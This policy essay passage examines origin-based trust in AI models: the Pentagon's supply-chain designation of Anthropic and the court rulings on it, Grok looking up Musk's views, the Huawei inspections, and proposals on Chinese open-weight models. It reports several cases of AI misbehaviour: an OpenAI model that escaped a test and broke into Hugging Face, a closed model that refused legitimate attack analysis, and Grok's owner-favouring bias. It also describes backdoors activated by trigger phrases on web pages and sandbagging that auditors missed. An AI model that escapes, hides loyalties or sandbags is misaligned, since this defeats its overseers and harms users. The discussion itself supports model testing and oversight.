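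If the government tested only foreign models, every disloyal model it caught would be foreign. This would also distort its records, as the China Initiative's focus on one country did.

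## American developers: the Anthropic designation and Grok's deference to Elon Musk

In March 2026 the US Defense Department designated an American AI company, Anthropic, a supply chain risk. The label lets the department keep a supplier out of its systems if the supplier might sabotage or manipulate them. Eight months earlier, users had noticed that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's American company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. A government that screened only foreign models would have examined neither company. The department did examine Anthropic, but its reasons had little to do with tests of Anthropic's model, Claude. It later cited the nationality of Anthropic's staff as a sign of risk.

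### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the department awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

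In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Anthropic argued that where AI-driven mass surveillance was legal, this was only because the law had not caught up with the technology. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and had offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

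The department held that the government, not a supplier, decides how the military uses a lawful tool. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were understandable but that no vendor would have a veto. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

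Anthropic did not agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no law allowed him to impose that ban. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the department's formal letter applied only to customers' use of Claude in their defence contracts.

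### From an open refusal to a hidden threat

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, also wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party" with possible hidden biases or backdoors. He gave four reasons why the risk had grown:

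- Anthropic had insisted on restrictions that went beyond the law.
- It had asked for a role in approving operations. Michael later explained that Anthropic had said the department would have to call it for permission to make an exception.
- It had criticised the department in the press during the negotiations.
- One of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had since told the department that the company did not object to that use.

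A hidden bias that favoured Anthropic's views over the department's orders would be a hidden loyalty to the developer. The two restrictions were not a hidden loyalty, because Anthropic had written them into its terms and defended them in public. Michael's argument depends on treating the open refusal as a sign of future secret sabotage. Although a hostile supplier has more motive for sabotage than a friendly one, a company that planned to tamper with Claude secretly would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet.

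The government's technical argument narrowed during the lawsuit. The government did not contest Anthropic's evidence that it could not reach, alter or switch off a model once the department was running it. Michael had said in a declaration of 17 March that Anthropic would be reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the danger that the company might tamper with a new version before delivering it. The government also accepted that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other "black box" model.

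Lin noted that the department tests each new version before using it, and that the government gave no evidence that these tests would miss tampering. The government could have made a better case, because the AuditBench results suggest that a model can pass a good deal of questioning with something hidden in it. But this is a reason to examine every supplier's models more thoroughly, and it doesn't make Anthropic's more suspect than OpenAI's or Google's.

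### The nationality of Anthropic's staff

In his declaration of 17 March, Michael also cited Anthropic's foreign staff, many of them Chinese, as a security risk, Axios reported at the time. He said other American AI companies had the same risk, but their leadership and conduct reduced it.

Beijing could plausibly pressure an employee to tamper with Claude's training, either through relatives in China or by invoking its National Intelligence Law. Clearance officials worry about foreign relatives for much the same reason. But Michael drew a conclusion about a model from the nationality of some of its developer's employees. For that conclusion to hold, Beijing would have to approach an employee with enough access to change the training, the employee would have to give in, and the change would have to get past both colleagues and the department's tests.

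The argument also cannot explain why the department singled out Anthropic. Suppose two AI companies each employ 200 Chinese citizens, and 1 in 10,000 such employees would tamper with a model for Beijing. The expected number of saboteurs is 0.02 at each company, so nationality gives no reason to exclude one and keep the other. If one company had twice as many Chinese employees, the expected number there would be 0.04. That might justify a few more security questions, but sabotage would still be very unlikely.

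By Michael's own account, then, leadership and conduct made the difference. Good leadership could reduce the danger from an insider if it meant, for example, requiring two people to approve any change to training and recording who made it. Officials could check for such precautions at every company, whatever passports its employees held. But the conduct Michael had criticised in his memo was mainly Anthropic's contract terms and its statements to the press. If he meant that conduct, his reasoning implies that a company could have reduced the risk from its Chinese employees by agreeing with the department about surveillance, even though such an agreement would not affect whether Beijing could put pressure on them.

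Nationality may have strengthened the case's rhetoric more than its logic. One of the laws the department used refers to sabotage by an "adversary", and an agent of Beijing fits that word more easily than a San Francisco company in a dispute over contract terms. The timing also suggests that staffing was not a main reason for the designation. Michael raised staffing two weeks after Hegseth signed the papers and eight days after Anthropic sued, and it was not among the memo's four reasons for the growing risk. Lin found that the department had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic before 2 March, despite those 18 months of vetting.

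Unlike applicants for a clearance, Anthropic's Chinese employees could not answer the suspicion, because the declaration directed it at them as a group. If such arguments succeeded, an AI company that wanted defence contracts would have a reason not to hire Chinese researchers. Many of these researchers already had cause to worry after the failed prosecutions of scientists of Chinese heritage.

### Two laws and two rulings

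The department had designated Anthropic twice, under separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. The wording of the laws is similar but not identical.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, add unwanted functions maliciously or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, extracting data or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
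| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to answer the accusation beforehand. She also held that the company did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which she read as aimed at covert acts rather than open positions on contract terms. The department had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who ran research and engineering, had written it instead.

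Lin doubted that officials believed what they had written. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

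The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk quotes the court's reasoning that the financial harm to one company was "relatively contained", while a suspension would have judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war. When the judges heard the case in May, two of them stressed how unpredictable AI is, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

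The judges divided the same way in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Rao joined. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. In their view, Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

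Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority read it as controlling something skilfully, with or without a bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The quotation comes from *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. A good practical argument for this reading is that if Claude refused an urgent request during a battle, soldiers could die whether its developer was malicious or merely cautious.

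Henderson replied in her dissent that Congress had written the law to stop deceptive and deliberately subversive acts. She argued that the majority's definition treats any supplier willing and able to enforce limits the department thinks unreasonable as certain to manipulate, rather than as merely posing a risk of it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

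The majority's reading of Section 4713 resembles President Eisenhower's 1953 replacement of the disloyalty standard with a security-risk standard. It lets the department exclude a supplier without showing that the supplier intends harm, but the label still suggests sabotage to customers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries after the designation, according to evidence the company gave Lin.

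The two courts disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", while the majority did not need to find ill will under Section 4713. That difference doesn't explain why one court saw retaliation for speech and the other saw an ordinary contract dispute. The courts also disagreed about fair notice. Lin relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own August ruling about Hesai, a Chinese company the department had listed as a Chinese military company. The appeals court had held that Hesai should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to respond before it was listed, but let the listing stand.

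Staff nationality played no part in Lin's reasoning. She wrote that once the government had backed away from its technical claims, "trust" was the only factor left that was specific to Anthropic, and she traced the loss of trust to the company's criticism of the department. As Stanciuc and CCIA describe them, the majority's reasons concern Claude's restrictions, the contract and the unpredictability of AI, not staff nationality. The nationality argument therefore remains untested, and the department could use it again against another company.

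On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Despite Anthropic's victory in California, the designation under Section 4713 bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in defence work unless the full court reverses the decision.

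### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

The evidence about Grok showed what the model did, and the department never had evidence of that kind about Claude. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The model could search the web and X, the social network that Musk also owns, and users could see what it searched for. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Of the 64 sources Grok cited, 54 were about Musk.

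Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, asked Grok the same question. It searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas, then answered "Israel". TechCrunch reporters also saw Grok look for Musk's views when they asked about immigration and abortion, but not when they asked about the best type of mango.

Willison then examined Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation, and found no instruction to consult Musk. He guessed that Grok had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and so checked Musk's opinion when asked for its own. His next experiment supported this guess. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, the model searched more widely and gave a long answer with a table comparing the arguments.

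xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. When users asked what Grok thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then looked up what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match the company's view. xAI changed the system prompt to require independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The change was quick and public, but it told the model to behave differently without removing whatever in its training had led it to defer to Musk. In November 2025 users were again posting answers that praised Musk absurdly, including one that rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed manipulative prompts.

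### Whether Grok had a hidden loyalty

Grok's deference to Musk resembled a hidden loyalty in some ways, since it favoured one person, it could spread his opinions to millions of users, and xAI had not disclosed it beforehand. But the searches were visible to anyone who looked, and there is no evidence that xAI trained Grok to make them. If xAI's explanation is right, the deference was a side effect, and the flaws in the code that DeepSeek's R1 wrote for Uyghurs and Tibetans may have been one too. The same standard should apply to both models, and on the available evidence neither had a hidden loyalty.

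Outsiders had to rely largely on xAI's account of the training, because the company had not released Grok 4's parameters or training data. Willison's experiment makes the explanation more likely but can't confirm it, because a model that xAI had trained to defer to Musk only when asked for its own opinion would have behaved the same way.

An earlier incident at xAI was more clearly deliberate. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. The bias came from an instruction rather than from training, so it was not a hidden loyalty in the strict sense either. But the incident shows that one insider at an American company could quietly bias a model in favour of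 its owner, without pressure from a foreign government.

Users caught both problems easily because the evidence was on the screen. If training had given Grok Musk's opinions, it would not have needed to search for them, and its answers would have looked like any other model's. To detect this influence, an auditor would have to compare Grok's answers with Musk's known views on many subjects, then repeat the comparison for other public figures, as in Lamerton and Roger's check, and for other companies' models.

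Rules based on origin would not prompt anyone to run such a test. Section 1532 targets companies linked to foreign adversaries, and CAISI's bias scores don't cover the opinions of a model's owner. On 14 July 2025, the day before xAI explained Grok's searches, the Defense Department announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as its agreement with Anthropic.

Few military users need Grok's opinion on Gaza, so the habit people noticed may have mattered little to the department. A bias towards Musk's businesses would matter more, because his company SpaceX sells launches and satellite services to the military. The department could test for such a bias by having Grok evaluate bids from SpaceX and a rival, then swapping the companies' names to see whether its recommendation changed.

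## The Huawei precedent and the 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In some ways an AI model is more like a mobile phone mast than an employee. A government buys it from a supplier, has no obligation to give that supplier a contract, and can usually find another. On this view the right precedent is the dispute over Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment carries phone and internet traffic in much of the world, rather than the loyalty boards.

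Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair two House committees, make this comparison in the foreword to their November 2026 report on Chinese AI, published by the House Homeland Security Committee. They recall that Congress's intelligence overseers warned in 2012 about Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier. Small and rural phone companies kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

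The American experience shows how much a late ban costs. Britain's is more useful for deciding whether to have a ban at all, because Britain inspected Huawei's products for a decade before excluding them.

### What Britain found in Huawei's equipment

BT, Britain's largest telephone company, chose Huawei as a supplier in 2005. In 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who searched the company's source code and hardware for weaknesses. The staff were British nationals with a high-level security clearance, so inspecting the products still depended on screening people.

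In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that the centre checking Huawei's equipment was staffed by Huawei employees. The government kept the centre but gave GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, more control over its senior appointments. It also set up an oversight board, led by a GCHQ official, that published a report every year.

The board's early reports were reassuring, but in 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance that Britain was managing the risks. In March 2019 it reported serious faults in how Huawei wrote software. In one version of a mobile base station's software, inspectors found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. When someone finds a flaw in such a library, the supplier has to fix every copy, and any it misses remain open to attack.

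The inspectors also had trouble confirming that the source code they read was the code running in British networks. Software companies convert source code into a form that machines can run, and Huawei's process for doing this was so untidy that repeating it did not reliably give the same result. Even if the inspectors in Banbury found no problems in the source code, they could therefore conclude little about the equipment in use elsewhere in Britain.

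The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises on these risks, said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. That judgment covered only the faults inspectors had found and could not rule out hidden ones. But it separated the question of Huawei's loyalty from the question of its engineering quality, which a phrase like "untrusted supplier" combines. Huawei's engineering was poor enough to endanger its customers whatever the company's loyalties were, and the same was true of DeepSeek's weak defences against hijacking.

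In January 2020 the British government classed Huawei as a "high-risk vendor", barred it from the most sensitive parts of the network and capped its share of the rest at 35%. The security agency gave several reasons for the classification, including Huawei's engineering, Chinese cyberattacks on Britain and China's power to give the company orders. The agency also wanted Britain to avoid depending on too few suppliers, since Huawei had only two large rivals there, Nokia and Ericsson.

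The compromise lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The British agency concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and was no longer confident that the risk could be managed. In July the government banned phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove all existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The government expected its decisions that year to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

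American lobbying and a rebellion among Conservative MPs had also put pressure on the government, so the technical reason was probably not the only one. Britain's stated reason for excluding Huawei was that inspection would no longer be good enough, not that inspectors had caught the company spying. A government can give that reason without accusing anybody, which no loyalty board could do when it dismissed an employee.

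### Whether a future order can reach a downloaded model

The strongest argument for judging a supplier by its country is that the country's government could later order it to compromise its products. China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to support state intelligence work, so a product that is safe today might not be after an update. Even a perfect inspection could not rule this out, because the government may not have given the order yet. Australia adopted this reasoning in August 2018, when it told phone companies to avoid 5G suppliers that were likely to be subject to a foreign government's extrajudicial directions. The guidance did not name China or Huawei.

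Huawei disputed that the law gave Beijing this power. In 2018 it submitted an opinion to American regulators from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that no Chinese law could require an equipment maker to install backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording of the statutes mattered little, because Chinese law does not effectively limit what the party and state can demand of a company. Clarke's reply is persuasive, but it means the 2017 law added little to the power Beijing already had.

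Other governments can compel companies too. The US Defense Secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions, and a buyer in Paris might reasonably wonder what else the US government could demand. Anthropic could refuse in public, sue the government and win in one of two courts, which DeepSeek could hardly do in Beijing. The two countries differ greatly in how well a developer can resist an order, but buyers outside both have to consider orders from each.

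How much the argument matters for AI depends on how the buyer runs the model.

| | Huawei network equipment | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier change it later? | Yes, through updates | Yes, at any time | No |
| Can the buyer confirm that it has the version inspectors checked? | With difficulty | No | Yes, by comparing the files |
| Can inspectors read how it works? | Mostly, from the source code | No | Only in part |
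| Can the supplier see the buyer's data? | Possibly, during maintenance | Yes | No, if the buyer isolates it |

An order that Beijing gives in 2027 cannot alter a copy of Kimi K3 that someone downloaded in 2026. The buyer can confirm that the file has not changed by computing a short fingerprint of it, which solves the problem that the inspectors in Banbury could not. But those inspectors could read source code line by line, and nobody can yet read a trillion parameters that way.

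Beijing could still have given its order before the release. A backdoor planted then would stay in the file, and the state could choose later when to use it. If the model works as an agent that reads web pages, for example, someone could activate the backdoor by publishing the trigger phrase on a page the model is likely to visit, which would change the copy's behavior without changing its parameters.

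Attacking through an open-weight model is harder than attacking through a software update. With Huawei equipment, China could in principle have waited for a crisis and then sent malicious software to a single network. With an open-weight model, it would have to build the attack in before knowing who would use the model, and leave the evidence on thousands of other people's computers, where auditors could examine it for years with better tools. A careful intelligence service might decide against it. An attack through a model that runs on the developer's own servers carries much less risk of discovery.

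Few buyers, however, keep one model for long. Suppose each new release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a hidden loyalty. If a company uses 20 successive versions instead of keeping the first, the chance that at least one contains a hidden loyalty rises from 0.1% to about 2%. Each new version is in effect an update, so the argument from compulsion applies to it too, except that the buyer can test it first and refuse it.

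A download can also contain more than parameters. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, cites a scan by the security company Protect AI that found about 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Another company, Pillar Security, showed how an attacker could hide instructions in the files that accompany a model. These dangers come from whoever uploaded the files, and buyers can reduce them by loading only the parameters and writing the accompanying files themselves.

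The National Intelligence Law is mainly a reason to examine each version of downloaded weights before adopting it. It is a much stronger reason to avoid a service hosted in China. Fedasiuk reports that each request to DeepSeek's V3 service can contain up to 100,000 words, so a start-up that uses it for a coding assistant sends parts of its code to Chinese servers all day.

### Excluding Chinese models

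The argument became urgent after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its parameters on July 27. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than its American rivals. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, American officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought that, given the dates, Fable 5 was unlikely to have had much influence on K3. Officials discussed responses ranging from disclosure rules to emergency powers over transactions involving Chinese models.

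Moolenaar and Garbarino's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal agencies, contractors' government work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Agencies and contractors could get waivers only in limited cases.

Their best argument is that waiting makes removal harder. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year, and nobody has a list of who uses them, because a company can download one without dealing with its developer. The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, and that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months. According to the foreword, a model can also be renamed and incorporated into other products,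 which makes it harder to find than a radio on a mast.

Six months is still short compared with the seven years that Britain gave its phone companies, and DoorDash said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. So the Huawei comparison overstates the harm of waiting for evidence when companies know which models they run. Companies that don't know would have to find the models first under a ban, just as they would for a later removal. The chairmen's proposal for a list of each product's AI components would help both groups.

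Exclusion would also do little about some of the dangers in the report. The foreword describes attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. American procurement rules do not stop criminals from using such models, so the attacker could still have run the tool even if every American company had already deleted its Chinese models.

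Few people dispute that the government may choose its own suppliers. In an article for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras argues that Washington should "regulate conduct, not code". He accepts that the government can decline to buy a particular AI product or prefer American ones, but opposes imposing such choices on private companies. He would instead use existing laws against fraud and the theft of trade secrets, and asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved. Fedasiuk takes the security risks more seriously but thinks a general ban would be unenforceable, because dozens of sites hold copies of DeepSeek and Qwen.

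Many opponents of a ban have money at stake. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI. A letter of 22 July from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. In December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported a similar appeal from the Business Software Alliance. These companies know best what a ban would cost them, but they would not bear all the damage if a model sabotaged a customer's software.

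### Testing models and watching servers

The Just Security article proposes testing every capable model, whatever its origin, and allowing only those that pass onto the American market. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Its best evidence is that the most alarming incidents of the summer involved American models. An OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack, the model mistook the request for hacking and refused. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. A rule based on origin would have banned GLM-5.2 and treated OpenAI as trustworthy.

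The article also answers the objection that China would never submit its models to an American test. China already requires developers, including foreign ones, to pass a government review of their models' content before offering them to the public.

The article's list of things to test for does not include hidden loyalties, and adding them would not be easy. The Banbury inspectors spent years with Huawei's source code and could say confidently only that the engineering was bad. Auditors of AI models have so far missed many planted loyalties, especially when they did not know whom the model served. A common test is still a good way to compare models' security, but a government that fears sabotage has reason to want more than a pass. A regulator also could not recall an open-weight model that failed a later test, because other people would already have copies.

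Anthropic agrees that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should be tested, but it also wants measures to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models. The Just Security article criticises these measures as a way to remove Anthropic's cheaper competitors. Anthropic does have an interest in removing them, but it is also one of the companies whose models the Chinese developers allegedly copied.

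*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, proposes that the government gather evidence about the risks of Chinese models while acting directly to weaken the companies that make them. It rejects both a ban on the models and indifference to them. In an earlier report, from June, CNAS (2026) asked the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and to set out how cloud companies should test models from developers they do not trust. Fedasiuk's similar plan would require models on American cloud services to meet minimum safety scores, and would keep contractors with sensitive government information from using models that process data where a foreign adversary can reach it.

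This approach is useful because it is fast. A company deciding whether to adopt a new model needs advice in the model's first week, and would otherwise rely on the developer's own claims. Seventy-two hours is enough to measure how vulnerable a model is to known attacks, but far too little to search for a concealed aim. In the sandbagging experiment, auditors misjudged most of the models even after 160 hours. An early report of no problems could therefore give people more confidence in a model's safety than the tests justified.

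The plan's testing half is also meant to identify dangerous models, while the other half, weakening Chinese developers, is meant to keep America ahead. Supporters would see reason to weaken those developers even if every Chinese model passed the tests. Fedasiuk expects minimum scores to exclude many Chinese models implicitly. Excluding them is fair if the scores measure a real danger and American models must meet the same minimums. If officials adjusted the threshold until the Chinese models failed, the test would become another marker for origin, much like the Joint Board's points for judo.

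Semafor quotes Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, as saying that the important question is "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on. Answering it fully addresses the concern about who can read users' data. Airbnb, for example, runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure, where an assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and Alibaba, which made Qwen, receives none of them. The same check would catch an American app that quietly sends its users' questions to Hangzhou, which a search for Chinese developers' names might miss. But a backdoor would work as well on a server in Virginia as on one in China, so checking the server doesn't show what the model was trained to do.

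The four positions are easier to combine than their supporters suggest, because each addresses a different concern. A bank could reasonably refuse any service hosted in China, test every model it downloads, and use only suppliers it knows well for its payment system.

### What the government has done

The latest binding action against government use of a Chinese model applies the first position to a single company. In an order dated 24 July 2026 and made public in October, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had. The order does for civilian agencies much of what Section 1532 does for the military, but it does not stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

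Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which was also the basis for the designation of Anthropic that an appeals court upheld. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the act to a 2017 directive against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Congress thus wrote it with foreign suppliers of software that receives updates in mind.

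Most of the reasons in the order concern servers and apps. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) lists them: DeepSeek's servers are in China, its service collects personal information, Chinese agencies could obtain what officials type, and its iPhone app has serious security flaws. None of these applies to a copy of R1 on an agency's own isolated machine. Only the concern that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" applies to such a copy, and that is true of any model.

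The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Perplexity's uncensored version of R1 would probably be covered, even if it ran on an American server. The order is therefore broader than most of its stated reasons justify. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception, for example by showing that they needed the product for a critical mission. If the 60 days ran from the date on the order, they ended in September, four weeks before the public notice.

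Moolenaar welcomed the order in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), and said his No Adversarial AI Act, which had not passed, would extend it to all models from foreign adversaries. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a gentler bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

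Diplomacy and trade also shape these decisions, as they did in Huawei's case. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an interagency panel had approved export restrictions on DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing. Five weeks later, Homeland Security signed its order against DeepSeek. The government could treat the company differently without any change in its models, because the two decisions had different diplomatic consequences.

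On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies' remote access to computing power. The rule and American companies' efforts to stop distillation may together put Chinese developers under severe pressure, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access*. American chip restrictions made Huawei's future products harder for Britain to assess. Restrictions on Moonshot could likewise change how it builds its next Kimi model, K4, and a good test result for K3 would then reveal less about K4. Copies of K3 that people already have would stay the same.

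### Who pays when a model is wrongly excluded

The main moral reason to allow more precaution with products than with people is that a government does a model no injustice by rejecting it. A model has no career to lose or family to support, whereas a dismissed engineer at Fort Monmouth lost years of work and a good reputation over someone else's conduct. A supplier has no similar claim to a government contract, and a buyer can reverse a mistaken ban by downloading the model again.

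Trusting a disloyal model can also do more harm than trusting a disloyal clerk, who works in only one office. Identical copies of the model might work in thousands of companies at once and respond to the same trigger on the same morning, which is another reason for caution.

How much caution is sensible depends on what the buyer would use instead. Let *q* be the chance that the suspected model has a harmful hidden loyalty, *q′* the chance for its replacement, *H* the damage such a loyalty would do and *C* the cost of switching, including the cost to other people. Exclusion is worthwhile if:

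(*q* − *q′*) × *H* > *C*

Suppose the chance of sabotage is 3 in 10,000 for a Chinese model and 1 in 10,000 for an American one. Switching to the American model is worth up to $200,000 in a system where sabotage would cost $1 billion, but only up to $200 in a system that summarises calls about lost luggage, where the worst damage is $1 million. So even if origin triples the risk, it may justify excluding a model from a power grid but not from a travel website. Buyers also need to test the replacement, because its own chance of sabotage, *q′*, is never zero.

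For people, *C* includes the harm to an innocent employee. For models that item disappears, but others remain:

- **Users** pay more or get a worse tool. In the most recent independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A company that cannot send its data to a closed model's developer may have no equally good substitute. Hugging Face would have had to manage an attack without GLM-5.2.
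- **Developers** lose sales and reputation. This applies to the Chinese company and also to Americans who built on its work. In April 2026 Moolenaar and Garbarino accused Airbnb and Anysphere of threatening critical infrastructure by building on "Chinese Communist AI models", in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). That was when they announced their investigation, seven months before they published its findings. Airbnb had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer.
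- **Researchers of the suspected nationality** may lose jobs, funding or collaborators when suspicion of a model spreads to people who share its makers' background.

The last group connects the two halves of the comparison. Not every rule against Chinese models targets Chinese people. A rule about companies that Beijing can command does not apply to a Chinese-born engineer in California, and the argument from legal compulsion gives a principled reason to restrict the companies but not the engineer.

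Some proposals have crossed that line. The House amendment of August 2025 counted a company as a foreign adversary entity if citizens of a covered nation held 20% of it. A San Francisco start-up could have qualified because its founder, a Chinese citizen who had lived in the city for ten years, owned a fifth of the shares. The Defense Department's argument about Anthropic's Chinese staff went further, since those employees owned nothing and the department accused none of them of wrongdoing.

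Officials can limit this harm by how they write and explain a rule. Britain called Huawei a high-risk vendor and excluded it, but said publicly that it did not blame the Chinese state for the flaws in the company's code. In his statement on the DeepSeek order, Moolenaar called the model "a tool for the CCP to spy, steal" and evade export controls. Removing DeepSeek protects an agency equally well however officials describe the model, but a Chinese graduate student looking for work in an American laboratory would probably prefer the British wording.
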